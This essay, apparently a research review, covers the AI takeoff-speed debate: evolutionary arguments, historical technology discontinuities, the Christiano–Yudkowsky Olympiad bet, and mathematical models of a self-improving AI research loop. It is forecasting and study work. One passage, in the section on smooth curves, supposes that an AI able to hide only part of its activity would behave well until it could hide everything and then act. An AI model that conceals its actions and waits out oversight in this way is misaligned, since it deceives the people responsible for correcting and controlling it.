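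A footnote in the paper describes how this could go wrong. Engineers might match *Homo erectus* at most tasks without building anything like its brain, just as chess programs beat people by methods that don't carry over to other human abilities. Language models fit this description fairly well, since they learned from human-written text and their strengths and weaknesses don't match those of any animal. The last step in evolution may have been short because of everything an ape's brain already contained, and nobody knows how much of that today's AI has.

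### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the abilities that make humans powerful (quoted in Richard Ngo, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, 2020). He argues that a chimpanzee's reproductive success doesn't depend much on designing technology, doing science or building up a culture, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could go unused for a very long time. When circumstances changed and such abilities began to aid reproduction, progress was quick. AI developers, by contrast, aim for usefulness all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise much more smoothly.

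In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses the analogy of studying physics for years and then turning to abstract algebra, which he would pick up much faster than a beginner. A graph of his ability would show a sudden jump in algebra but not in physics. The jump would come from his not having tried to learn algebra before, and he could have avoided it by starting with algebra.

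In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky objects that a special reason for the human jump is not evidence that AI will progress smoothly, and he calls that inference an argument from ignorance. Whatever evolution was selecting for, adding a fairly small number of genes to an ape produced a species that could master metallurgy and nuclear physics, which its ancestors had never needed. So a small change can open up many fields at once, and AI developers might come across one too. He accepts, however, that developers who aim for general ability may well reach it with systems much simpler than a chimpanzee's brain.

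Yudkowsky also pointed out that no chimpanzees got 10% of the way to the Moon. AI now has a roughly comparable middle stage, with systems that can prove famous theorems and translate huge programs but still can't do many ordinary jobs. These systems are very useful long before they match people in every area. Christiano predicted this and Yudkowsky did not, though a later jump in ability is still possible.

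Ngo breaks Christiano's argument into two questions. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change. He describes these numbers as very rough.

On the first question, he considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. Culture may not be very useful until a species has nearly human abilities in other respects (40%), evolution may not have selected for it directly (45%), or it may be too complex for them to acquire (15%). Christiano's argument fits the second explanation best. But if the first is right, abilities could jump even when something is selecting for them all along. For example, if each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill, the skill lasts for 10 learners on average. At 95% it lasts for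 20, and at 99% for 100. A gradual improvement in memory or attention could therefore suddenly make culture useful. One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on may still grow gradually.

On the second question, Ngo notes that AI researchers have overlooked important ideas before. The field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the networks' limits. Computing power keeps growing while researchers neglect an idea, so the idea may have a much larger effect when somebody finally tries it. Developers also have trouble specifying what they want, so they may train a system on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that its skills carry over to others. General ability would then arise as a side effect, much as it did in evolution. In a footnote, Ngo adds a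 point in Christiano's favour, which is that people can fill in for whatever an AI lacks, whereas an animal has to do everything itself to survive.

A reader combined the two percentages and calculated that Christiano's answer has only a 15% chance of being right if it needs a yes to both questions. But others in the same discussion thought a yes to the first question would support a fast takeoff, since people are more likely to stumble on a simple change than a complicated one. Ngo moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff, because the argument covers a small part of what matters. The percentages are weak evidence, since careful readers disagree about which view an answer supports.

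### Brains or culture

Better brains may account for only a small part of the jump. Modern humans lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and their brains were much the same as those of the people who later built computers. The difference was how much people had learned from one another.

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the sudden jump in human abilities is not evidence that AI will make a similar jump (the "sharp left turn"). Nearly all of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, because only its genes carry information to the next generation. Humans found a way to pass on what they had learned, so their jump had a cause specific to evolution. Language models already get much of this benefit by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, so there is less reason to expect them to repeat the jump.

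Yudkowsky had considered a similar argument ten years earlier. He grants that going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot, but he doubts that humans are anywhere near the limit of how well knowledge can be shared. People need years of schooling to learn what their teachers know, whereas an AI can copy itself and might transfer a skill completely, like "thousands of mutually telepathic Einsteins". He also cites the printing press. The gains that followed it seem to have been even larger than earlier ones, though people had already shared knowledge by speech and writing for thousands of years. If the human jump came mostly from culture, it is weaker evidence that a better brain brings huge gains and stronger evidence that better sharing does.

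François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, takes the cultural argument furthest. In his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he argues that most human intelligence is in civilization's books, tools and science. He says that children who grow up without human contact don't develop human intelligence, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't go on to solve the world's major problems. He also argues that civilization has been improving itself for a very long time, but its progress has been roughly linear. He thinks no single person could build an AI smarter than themselves, and no single AI could either. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds to the essay passage by passage.

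In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky argues that knowledge of Go was also a product of civilization. Players built it up over many generations, and no individual could have reinvented it. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it in three days by playing against itself. He also disputes the claim about linear progress, since the world economy has grown exponentially, and he argues that differences between people are a poor guide to what is possible because everyone has nearly the same brain. To consider whether brains hold back AI research, he imagines researchers who think a thousand times faster but still have to wait for their computers. He guesses that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, which would still be a large gain.

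Go is a favourable case because its rules describe the whole game and a program can play as many games as needed. In medicine, an AI would have to wait for patients to recover. Chollet's objection is therefore stronger in fields where learning depends on slow real-world results. His comparison of one AI with one person is weaker, because a company that has trained a model can run thousands of copies of it. It is fairer to compare those copies with a research community, and communities of people already build AI.

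### A simple core of intelligence

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead argues from the brain, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has found. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units with a similar layered structure, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning method throughout. The design fits in the genome and changed little after humans split from chimpanzees, yet people with that same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes believes that language models lack this core and will never become superintelligent, though he doesn't defend that belief in the essay.

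He expects the new method to look unimportant for a long time. He guesses that once it does something impressive that suggests AGI, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He reads *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years of AI, as requiring millions of person-years for the same step.

The difference comes from how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful early but then has trouble going beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language without a full one to copy. It gets no head start from imitation, so its developers must solve nearly every problem before it can compete with language models. Byrnes thinks little is left to solve by then. The developers could make the system larger, speed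 it up and run many copies.

Under these assumptions, takeoff is sharp even if AI does none of the research, because a team of 15 people can do 30 person-years of work in two years. A thousand researchers would need 3,000 years to do 3 million person-years of work, so a scenario like *AI 2027* can be fast only if AI does most of it. In Bostrom's formula, Byrnes's takeoff is fast because recalcitrance is low, while the one in *AI 2027* is fast because optimization power is enormous. Byrnes expects the transition to take at most about two years, and possibly less than a week if a single training run crosses the whole gap. Self-improvement would shorten only the end of it. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train such a system, so a small group could do it without a data centre.

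The first commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replies that language models have a simple core too. Much of it would fit in a 30-page guide, but developing it into today's systems took many years of research. The commenter expects early versions of a brain-like method to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computing power as the brain. Somebody would run them on a large cluster anyway, or combine them with language models. Such a system could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

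Byrnes had pointed to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from scratch, as a case where reaching a skilled player's level was hard and going far beyond it was easy. The commenter puts a skilled player about 2 standard deviations above the middle of the human range and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above it. AlphaZero gained roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computing power, so going from the first level to the second took something like 30 to 300 times as much. For AI systems that match top humans more generally, the commenter expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement would need nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

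Byrnes challenges people who expect a smooth takeoff to name the slow step between an impressive system and a superintelligent one. The commenter proposes efficiency, because closing a thousandfold gap with the brain takes time. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes says that the many efficiency gains in language models came largely from their dependence on data and computing power, and that a brain-like system would not need to repeat them. Nobody can check this until the brain-like method exists, and his figure of 0 to 30 person-years is a guess for the same reason. The existence of the brain shows that such a method is possible, but not how much work it would take to copy.

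Byrnes explains how a simple idea could stay hidden for so long by pointing to the study of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. He expects people to find the missing core too, using language models only as research aids comparable to search engines. It now looks less likely that the models' role will be so limited. If AI finds the missing core, the new method will arrive in a world that AI has already changed, which makes his picture of an unprepared world less plausible.

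### One history

Evolution has produced human-level intelligence only once that we know of, and it may have taken a lot of luck. On planets where evolution failed to produce it, nobody is around to notice. Yudkowsky compares this to a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which normally takes ten hours or even a hundred. For the lucky few who open all five, the hundred-hour locks won't have taken noticeably longer than the ten-hour ones, so we can't tell much from their times about which locks were hard.

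By the same reasoning, very unlikely steps in evolution should be spread widely over the Earth's history. The step from ape to human is not a plausible candidate, because it took only about five million years out of four billion. A step that depended on great luck is more likely to have come much earlier, for instance between spiders and lizards. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that evolution could get from apes to people without a freak accident or a brain a hundred times larger.

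We can't separate the causes using the evolutionary record, because larger brains, better brain design, language and larger populations all developed in the same line of apes. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo imagines an experiment that would help, in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization and see whether they get there more smoothly than humans did. Shah expects that they would, while Ngo leans slightly towards a jump similar to the human one. Even if somebody could run the experiment, it would measure the speed of progress in monkey generations, and nobody knows how many generations correspond to a year of AI engineering.

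## The record of past technologies and of AI itself

Evolution has produced human-level intelligence only once, but people have developed thousands of technologies, and for many of them we know how fast they improved. Sceptics of a fast takeoff think these histories are a better guide to AI than human evolution is. Hanson made this case in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, and Christiano made a new version of it in 2018.

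### Many small improvements

Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, much as industry did. As Astral Codex Ten summarizes his view, people improve many technologies over decades, and each one helps inventors build the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. The world changes enormously, but nobody can name the day it industrialized. A graph of Britain's output has no visible jump at the Industrial Revolution.

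If progress comes in many small pieces, one project can't easily get far ahead. Suppose a good AI system needs 200 improvements of equal value and one project secretly finds ten of them. It has a 5% advantage and still depends on everyone else for most of what it uses. If the system needs only four improvements, a project that secretly finds one has a quarter of the total value to itself. Hanson thought AI depended on many small improvements, and that many of the secrets would leak anyway.

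Yudkowsky expected foom instead. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes his timescale as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

### The worse version comes first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it earlier. He also argues that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have nearly as large an effect. If both claims are true, extremely powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

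Profit gives people a reason to build weaker versions of a powerful AI first. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that could transform the world but not take it over. The earlier investors would have had six months of enormous profits.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. He imagines AI doubling the speed of AI research as a whole, even after allowing for every delay. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, not when it is thousands of times faster. If some system could foom in a day, he says, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have done it first.

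Gradual progress of this kind could still be over quickly. If the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, an infinite number would take only 24 months in total.

Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. He thought it very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research for a long time and then suddenly started. He had chosen his test, a four-year doubling of world output before a one-year doubling, partly because he believed output had never sped up more abruptly than that. A reader pointed out that one set of estimates contains two sharper accelerations, around the beginning of farming. Christiano accepted the correction, though he doubted the ancient figures.

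### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collected historical data on 38 trends in about 21 fields to find out how common sudden progress is. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the invention came 95 years early.

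The researchers called a jump moderate if it was equal to 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it was equal to more. They called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of 10 years or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events, including the seven in this table, caused all of the large, robust jumps.

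| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ship | about 400 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
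| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

The researchers looked for large jumps where they expected to find them, so 12 out of 38 overstates how common such jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate survey of 50 technologies, 12 of which had big jumps, and guesses that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, writes that large jumps were more common than she had expected. They accounted for 14% of progress in the average trend.

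Many of the jumps were in qualities secondary to the technology's main purpose. The Paris Gun fired a shell about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but the gun was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. Germany built it mainly to frighten Parisians. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The 16 trends in secondary features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. None of the six trends in how well a product did its main job had a large jump.

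This supports Christiano's reply about chimpanzees, that sudden gains are more likely in abilities that nothing has been selecting for. AI companies work hard to make their systems useful, so on this evidence usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. The AI trends in the study were also smooth. The rating of the best chess program never got ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, wasn't ten years ahead of its trend either, although the researchers had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with.

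However, a ten-year threshold is too coarse for the takeoff debate. An AI that arrived nine years early would not count as a jump, even though many of the takeoffs people argue about are shorter than that.

Jumps may also be a sign of faster progress to come. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that somebody should check. If the link is real, a jump in AI progress would be a reason to doubt that the old pace will return.

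AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that any particular technology is unlikely to progress discontinuously. It calls the arguments for treating AGI as an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

### Smooth curves and sudden effects

Yudkowsky thinks histories like these look smooth partly because people choose what to plot after they know what happened. An hour before Fermi's pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. Someone can always find a precursor like this and call the result gradual, but that wouldn't have helped anyone predict it.

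The *Great Eastern* shows how much the measured size of a technological jump depends on the curve chosen for comparison. The ship came about 400 years early compared with an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. No one built a larger ship for about forty years.

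His other objection is that a technology can improve steadily while what people can do with it changes abruptly, as with the flight in the table. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further over the next sixteen years, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could cover the distance. It crossed about four times as fast as the best ship.

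Long tasks could create a threshold like this for AI. Suppose a research project takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will almost never finish. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. Tests of single steps would show only small improvements, even as the AI went from useless to good at completing whole projects.

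A threshold can be predictable. Grace points out that a missile has to travel very fast to reach another continent, so anyone comparing the trends for rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted the jump in 1957. To predict a jump in AI, forecasters would similarly have to know which ability matters and how much of it is enough.

Yudkowsky also thinks that a nearly complete technology may have very little of the effect of the complete one. He says nobody released a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have reason to behave well and wait until it could hide everything, when it might act.

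Christiano answered that if technologies often went straight from useless to transformative, some AI products should already have done so. Yudkowsky suggested AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and was the first good enough to begin replacing laboratory methods. Christiano guessed that its economic value was small. Yudkowsky again blamed regulation, saying that designing a vaccine already took only a day and the rest of the time went on getting approval. The example could not settle their disagreement because they were looking for different kinds of jump.

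Astral Codex Ten uses the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which one side compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, the other compares it to the atomic bomb, and neither runs out of past events to cite. AI Impacts' count avoids some of this because its researchers applied one rule to every case, but someone still has to decide which cases resemble AI.

### Two readings of AlphaGo

Both sides cite as evidence AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Shortly before, the best programs had needed a head start of several stones to beat professionals. Yudkowsky stresses that AlphaGo added few new ideas to existing AI and still broke the trend in playing strength. He argues that if most of AlphaGo's components had been enough to produce most of its strength, earlier programs would have come much closer to it.

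Christiano thinks people overestimate AlphaGo's jump. In another conversation from 2021, he discussed with Cotra and Yudkowsky whether AlphaGo was a special case, and argued that it could improve so much because people had invested so little in Go before. A single programmer had written most of Zen, one of the leading earlier programs, while DeepMind had a whole team and Google's computers. Christiano expected strength to look much smoother on a graph that accounted for the rise in spending. He roughly estimated that the strongest later version was about six years ahead of the old trend, which would fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

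A reader of Astral Codex Ten thought this defence was too flexible to be useful. The reader accepted that the rating of DeepMind's Go program may have risen smoothly inside the company's London office between 2014 and 2018. But people had been working on computer Go for 54 years, and everyone outside that office saw a sudden leap.

These readings are compatible. AlphaGo's well-funded team moved into a neglected field and made several years of progress at once. Its success is therefore evidence for a sudden takeoff only if the path to superintelligence is similarly neglected.

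By 2021 Christiano expected companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI before any takeoff, which would leave few big, cheap discoveries for one team to make. Yudkowsky replied that investors can put a lot of money into a field and still miss the approach that works. Plenty of people were spending money on travel when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and companies were spending billions on better software when about 15 people built AlphaGo. Whether a field counts as crowded depends on how broadly one defines it.

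Christiano replies that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in an important field people notice it and invest in it before it pulls ahead. This pattern makes an AlphaGo-style surprise less likely among language models, which now attract enormous investment. His argument is weaker for a method like the one Byrnes expects, which would look unimportant until it was nearly finished.

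### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky could both explain the past, so they looked for a prediction on which they disagreed. In late 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for the world's best school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

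Neither man thought gold was likely, so the result could shift a neutral observer's view only to a limited degree. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano gave it 8%, so after a win, someone who had trusted them equally might trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. A failure, to which Christiano gave 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, would favour Christiano by a factor of only 1.1. Christiano first endorsed this way of updating, then withdrew the recommendation because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

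He also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He thought it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on the slow, smooth growth of models.

In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), traders on prediction markets had considered this unlikely. Christiano had said on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would judge his bet with Yudkowsky by that year's contest. He later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

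The win is weaker evidence of sudden progress than it might seem. Google's system had scored 28 points the year before, enough for silver. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. It uses a difficulty scale on which those five scored between 5 and 25 and the sixth scored 50. Contests usually include two hard problems, but this one had only one, which both systems failed to solve. With a more typical set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold. Epoch AI considers reliability the main advance, since the systems wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap.

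Christiano had also warned that the bet would not test the main disagreement. AI theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in it, so his view allowed for a jump there. The bet is better evidence that he underestimated how soon AI would be good at mathematics, and that underestimate has since become much clearer.

Others had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by more. In 2021, Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad work, predicted that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on a test of school mathematics much easier than the Olympiad, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

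### What language models did to the forecasts

Language models have been general but uneven for years, which none of the three men clearly predicted. Hanson expected AI to be able to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing, but the reverse happened. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of scanned human brains, which now looks unlikely.

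Hanson's view of competition has held up much better. Google and OpenAI solved the same five Olympiad problems in the same month with somewhat different methods, and a smaller company, Harmonic, solved them too. This would have been unlikely if one project had been getting far ahead of the rest. Language models also get much of their ability from huge amounts of human knowledge, which fits Hanson's belief that what a system knows matters more than a clever design.

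Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that AI had turned out even less like Hanson's predictions than he himself had expected. GPT-3 had picked up many skills from one simple training method, while Hanson had expected separate tools for separate jobs. But Yudkowsky had thought real AI would probably come from a small group, and large companies now lead the field. When Christiano said trillions of dollars would go into AI before the end, Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" by his model. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI.

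Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view ruled out too little to earn credit when it turned out right. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised if AI became a big deal within ten years without reaching AGI. He listed events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a single model costing $10 trillion to train. Christiano did not expect to see many such programmers, and he expected a model that expensive only after the dangerous period had begun.

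Christiano's clearest success was predicting that poor coding assistants would gradually become good ones and greatly speed up programming before any takeoff. He underestimated how fast revenue would grow. He guessed that OpenAI's Codex would start below $10 million a year and double annually, reaching at most about $80 million after three years. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached a rate of $1 billion a year six months after its public release. Revenue from that one product jumped, as Yudkowsky had thought possible, but the jump came after several years in which people already found weaker assistants useful.

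Christiano also expected competitors to reduce Nvidia's large profits on AI chips. Instead, Nvidia became the world's most valuable company. A firm can evidently keep a big lead for years in a crowded and very profitable market, so heavy investment doesn't guarantee rivals will stay close.

World output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone one, so it cannot yet settle the argument. AI might become superhuman before weaker versions have spread through the economy. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that less than four years will pass between AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He expects businesses to take longer than that to adopt the first kind. Christiano could then be right that weaker AI comes first but wrong that output will double over four years before it first doubles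 in one.

The researchers in all of this history also thought at human speed. Yudkowsky asked what would happen to chip design if the designers thought a million times faster. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd to expect their next generation of chips to take another year and a half just because earlier generations did.

Christiano answers that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that there is a huge difference between a chain reaction with a *k* of 0.999 and one with 1.001. But the length of a generation matters too, as it did in Fermi's pile. If each generation of AI took a month, a loop with a *k* of 1.001 would need about 58 years to double.

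## Mathematical models of the self-improvement loop

That example depends on how strong the loop is and how long each generation takes, and so do the mathematical models of self-improvement. Most of these models start from an equation economists use for technological progress in general. The modellers replace the human researchers in it with AI and work out whether progress then speeds up or fades.

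### From Jones's equation to a runaway loop

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how fast a technology improves:

dA/dt = δ × L^a × A^(1 − b)

A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent *a* accounts for duplicated effort. If *a* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent *b* accounts for how much harder new ideas are to find as the technology advances.

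Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^a × A^(−b). If the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises. If b is 1, it halves every time A doubles. A fixed group of researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially only because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown too.

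In models of AI, A usually stands for efficiency, meaning how much work a system gets out of a given amount of compute. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the amount of compute, C, stays fixed. The workforce is then L = C × A, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^a × A^(1 − b) = k × A^p

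Here p = 1 + a − b, and k = δ × C^a. The growth rate is k × A^(p − 1). This *k* only scales the growth rate and is unrelated to the *k* of Fermi's pile. If *a* is larger than *b*, then p is above 1 and the growth rate rises as AI improves; if *a* is smaller, it falls. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, like Yudkowsky's bonds with the interest reinvested.

Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = a/b is the returns to research. Suppose r is 1.2. When cumulative research doubles, efficiency doubles 1.2 times, which makes it 2.3 times as high. The AI workforce also becomes 2.3 times as large. Progress accelerates because a doubled workforce would have been enough to maintain its pace.

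The philosopher Toby Ord uses *r* for the exponent *p*, rather than for *a/b*, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which can cause confusion. The threshold is 1 for both quantities, but other values differ. For example, when *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, *a/b* is 1.2 and *p* is 1.1.

The step L = C × A makes two large assumptions. One is that AI already does all the research, so the equation starts at the third of the five stages and can't be used to estimate how far away that stage is. The other is that better AI amounts to more researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that this is natural if the improvement makes AI cheaper to run. If it makes AI cheaper to train, developers get a more capable system instead of more copies. The modeller then has to assume that capability converts into a number of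 researchers at a steady rate, which the paper calls potentially questionable.

### Three values of the exponent

To see how much p matters, start with A at 1 and *k* at 0.7 a year, so that the first doubling takes about a year. Solving the equation gives the time it takes to reach any level A:

t = (1 − A^(1 − p)) / (k × (p − 1))

If p is above 1, A^(1 − p) shrinks to zero as A grows, so A reaches infinity after 1/(k × (p − 1)) years. The table shows the results for three values of p, with exponential growth for comparison.

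| p | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to 1,000 times the start | Time to 1,000,000 times | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.3 months | 23 months | 14 years | 43 years | never |
| 1.0 | 11.9 months | 11.9 months | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| 1.1 | 11.5 months | 6 months | 7 years | 11 years | 14 years |
| 1.3 | 10.7 months | 7 weeks | 4.2 years | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |

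The first doubling times of these loops differ by less than two months, but one loop fades and the other two explode. Yudkowsky's "keyhole" between petering out and going foom is exactly p = 1, so he is right that it is tiny in the long run. The time to the next thousandfold improvement depends less sharply on p. It is 14 years when p is 0.9 and seven years when p is 1.1. If AI software has room for only a thousandfold improvement, the fading loop takes only twice as long as the exploding one to reach that limit.

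An r below 1 wouldn't by itself guarantee a slow takeoff, because a fading loop can still be very fast if it starts fast enough. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one such company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Suppose full automation multiplies the workforce by a thousand, with *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.6. Progress immediately becomes about 32 times as fast. It then fades because p is 0.9, but AI still becomes a thousand times as efficient in a little over five months. This calculation assumes that experiments keep up with the extra researchers, which many people doubt.

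An exploding loop can likewise look ordinary for most of the time before it explodes. For any p above 1, the growth rate has only doubled halfway to the point where the equation reaches infinity, and it is ten times the starting rate 90% of the way there. In Chan and colleagues' example, p is 1.39 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the growth rate is ten times the starting rate after about 17 months. The equation reaches infinity only two months later.

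Nobody in this debate expects an infinite result. In 1960 three researchers fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fitted a very long stretch of history before it stopped working, and AI modellers hope their curves will also fit well over some large range of improvement.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recount this episode in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, then ask how well anyone could predict the date even if the equation were true. In their version, improvements arrive at random, and more often as AI gets better. The threshold is the same, but the date becomes uncertain, and the uncertainty doesn't shrink relative to the time remaining. If every improvement doubles A and p is 1.39, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always about 37% of its average, whether that average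 is two years or two weeks.

They also work out how soon an observer could tell an accelerating loop from a steady one. If each improvement makes AI 10% better, their formula implies that someone who sees every improvement as it arrives and accepts a 5% risk of error needs to see about 29 of them. By then, AI is about 15 times as good as at the start, and roughly two-thirds of the time until its capability becomes infinite in the model has passed. Real observers would need longer because they see papers and product releases instead of a clean list of improvements.

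### How long each round takes

In the standard model, each improvement immediately speeds up further improvement. Ord examines what changes when this feedback takes time, and concludes that growth approaching infinity at a fixed date is much harder to achieve than the economists' equation implies.

Ord's first result is that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. This can't happen when dA/dt is k × A^p, because growth is then either exponential or slower, or reaches infinity at some date. But it does happen when dA/dt is A × ln(A). With time in years and A starting at 2, A is about 7 after one year, 170 after two, a million after three and 27 million billion after four. This equation could apply if each AI researcher's output grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Ord considers this a narrow possibility,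 since a small amount of duplicated effort or a shortage of easy ideas would prevent it.

When improvements arrive in separate rounds, growth can be extremely fast without becoming infinite. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. Over six rounds, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 11 trillion. If a round takes a year, this growth takes six years, but A is never infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year.

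The effect is large in less extreme cases too. For the fastest loop in the table, with a p of 1.3, A in the smooth equation reaches about 450 after four years and becomes infinite before five. If improvements feed back only once a year, with the same loop strength, A is 14 after four years, 34 after five and about 225,000 after ten.

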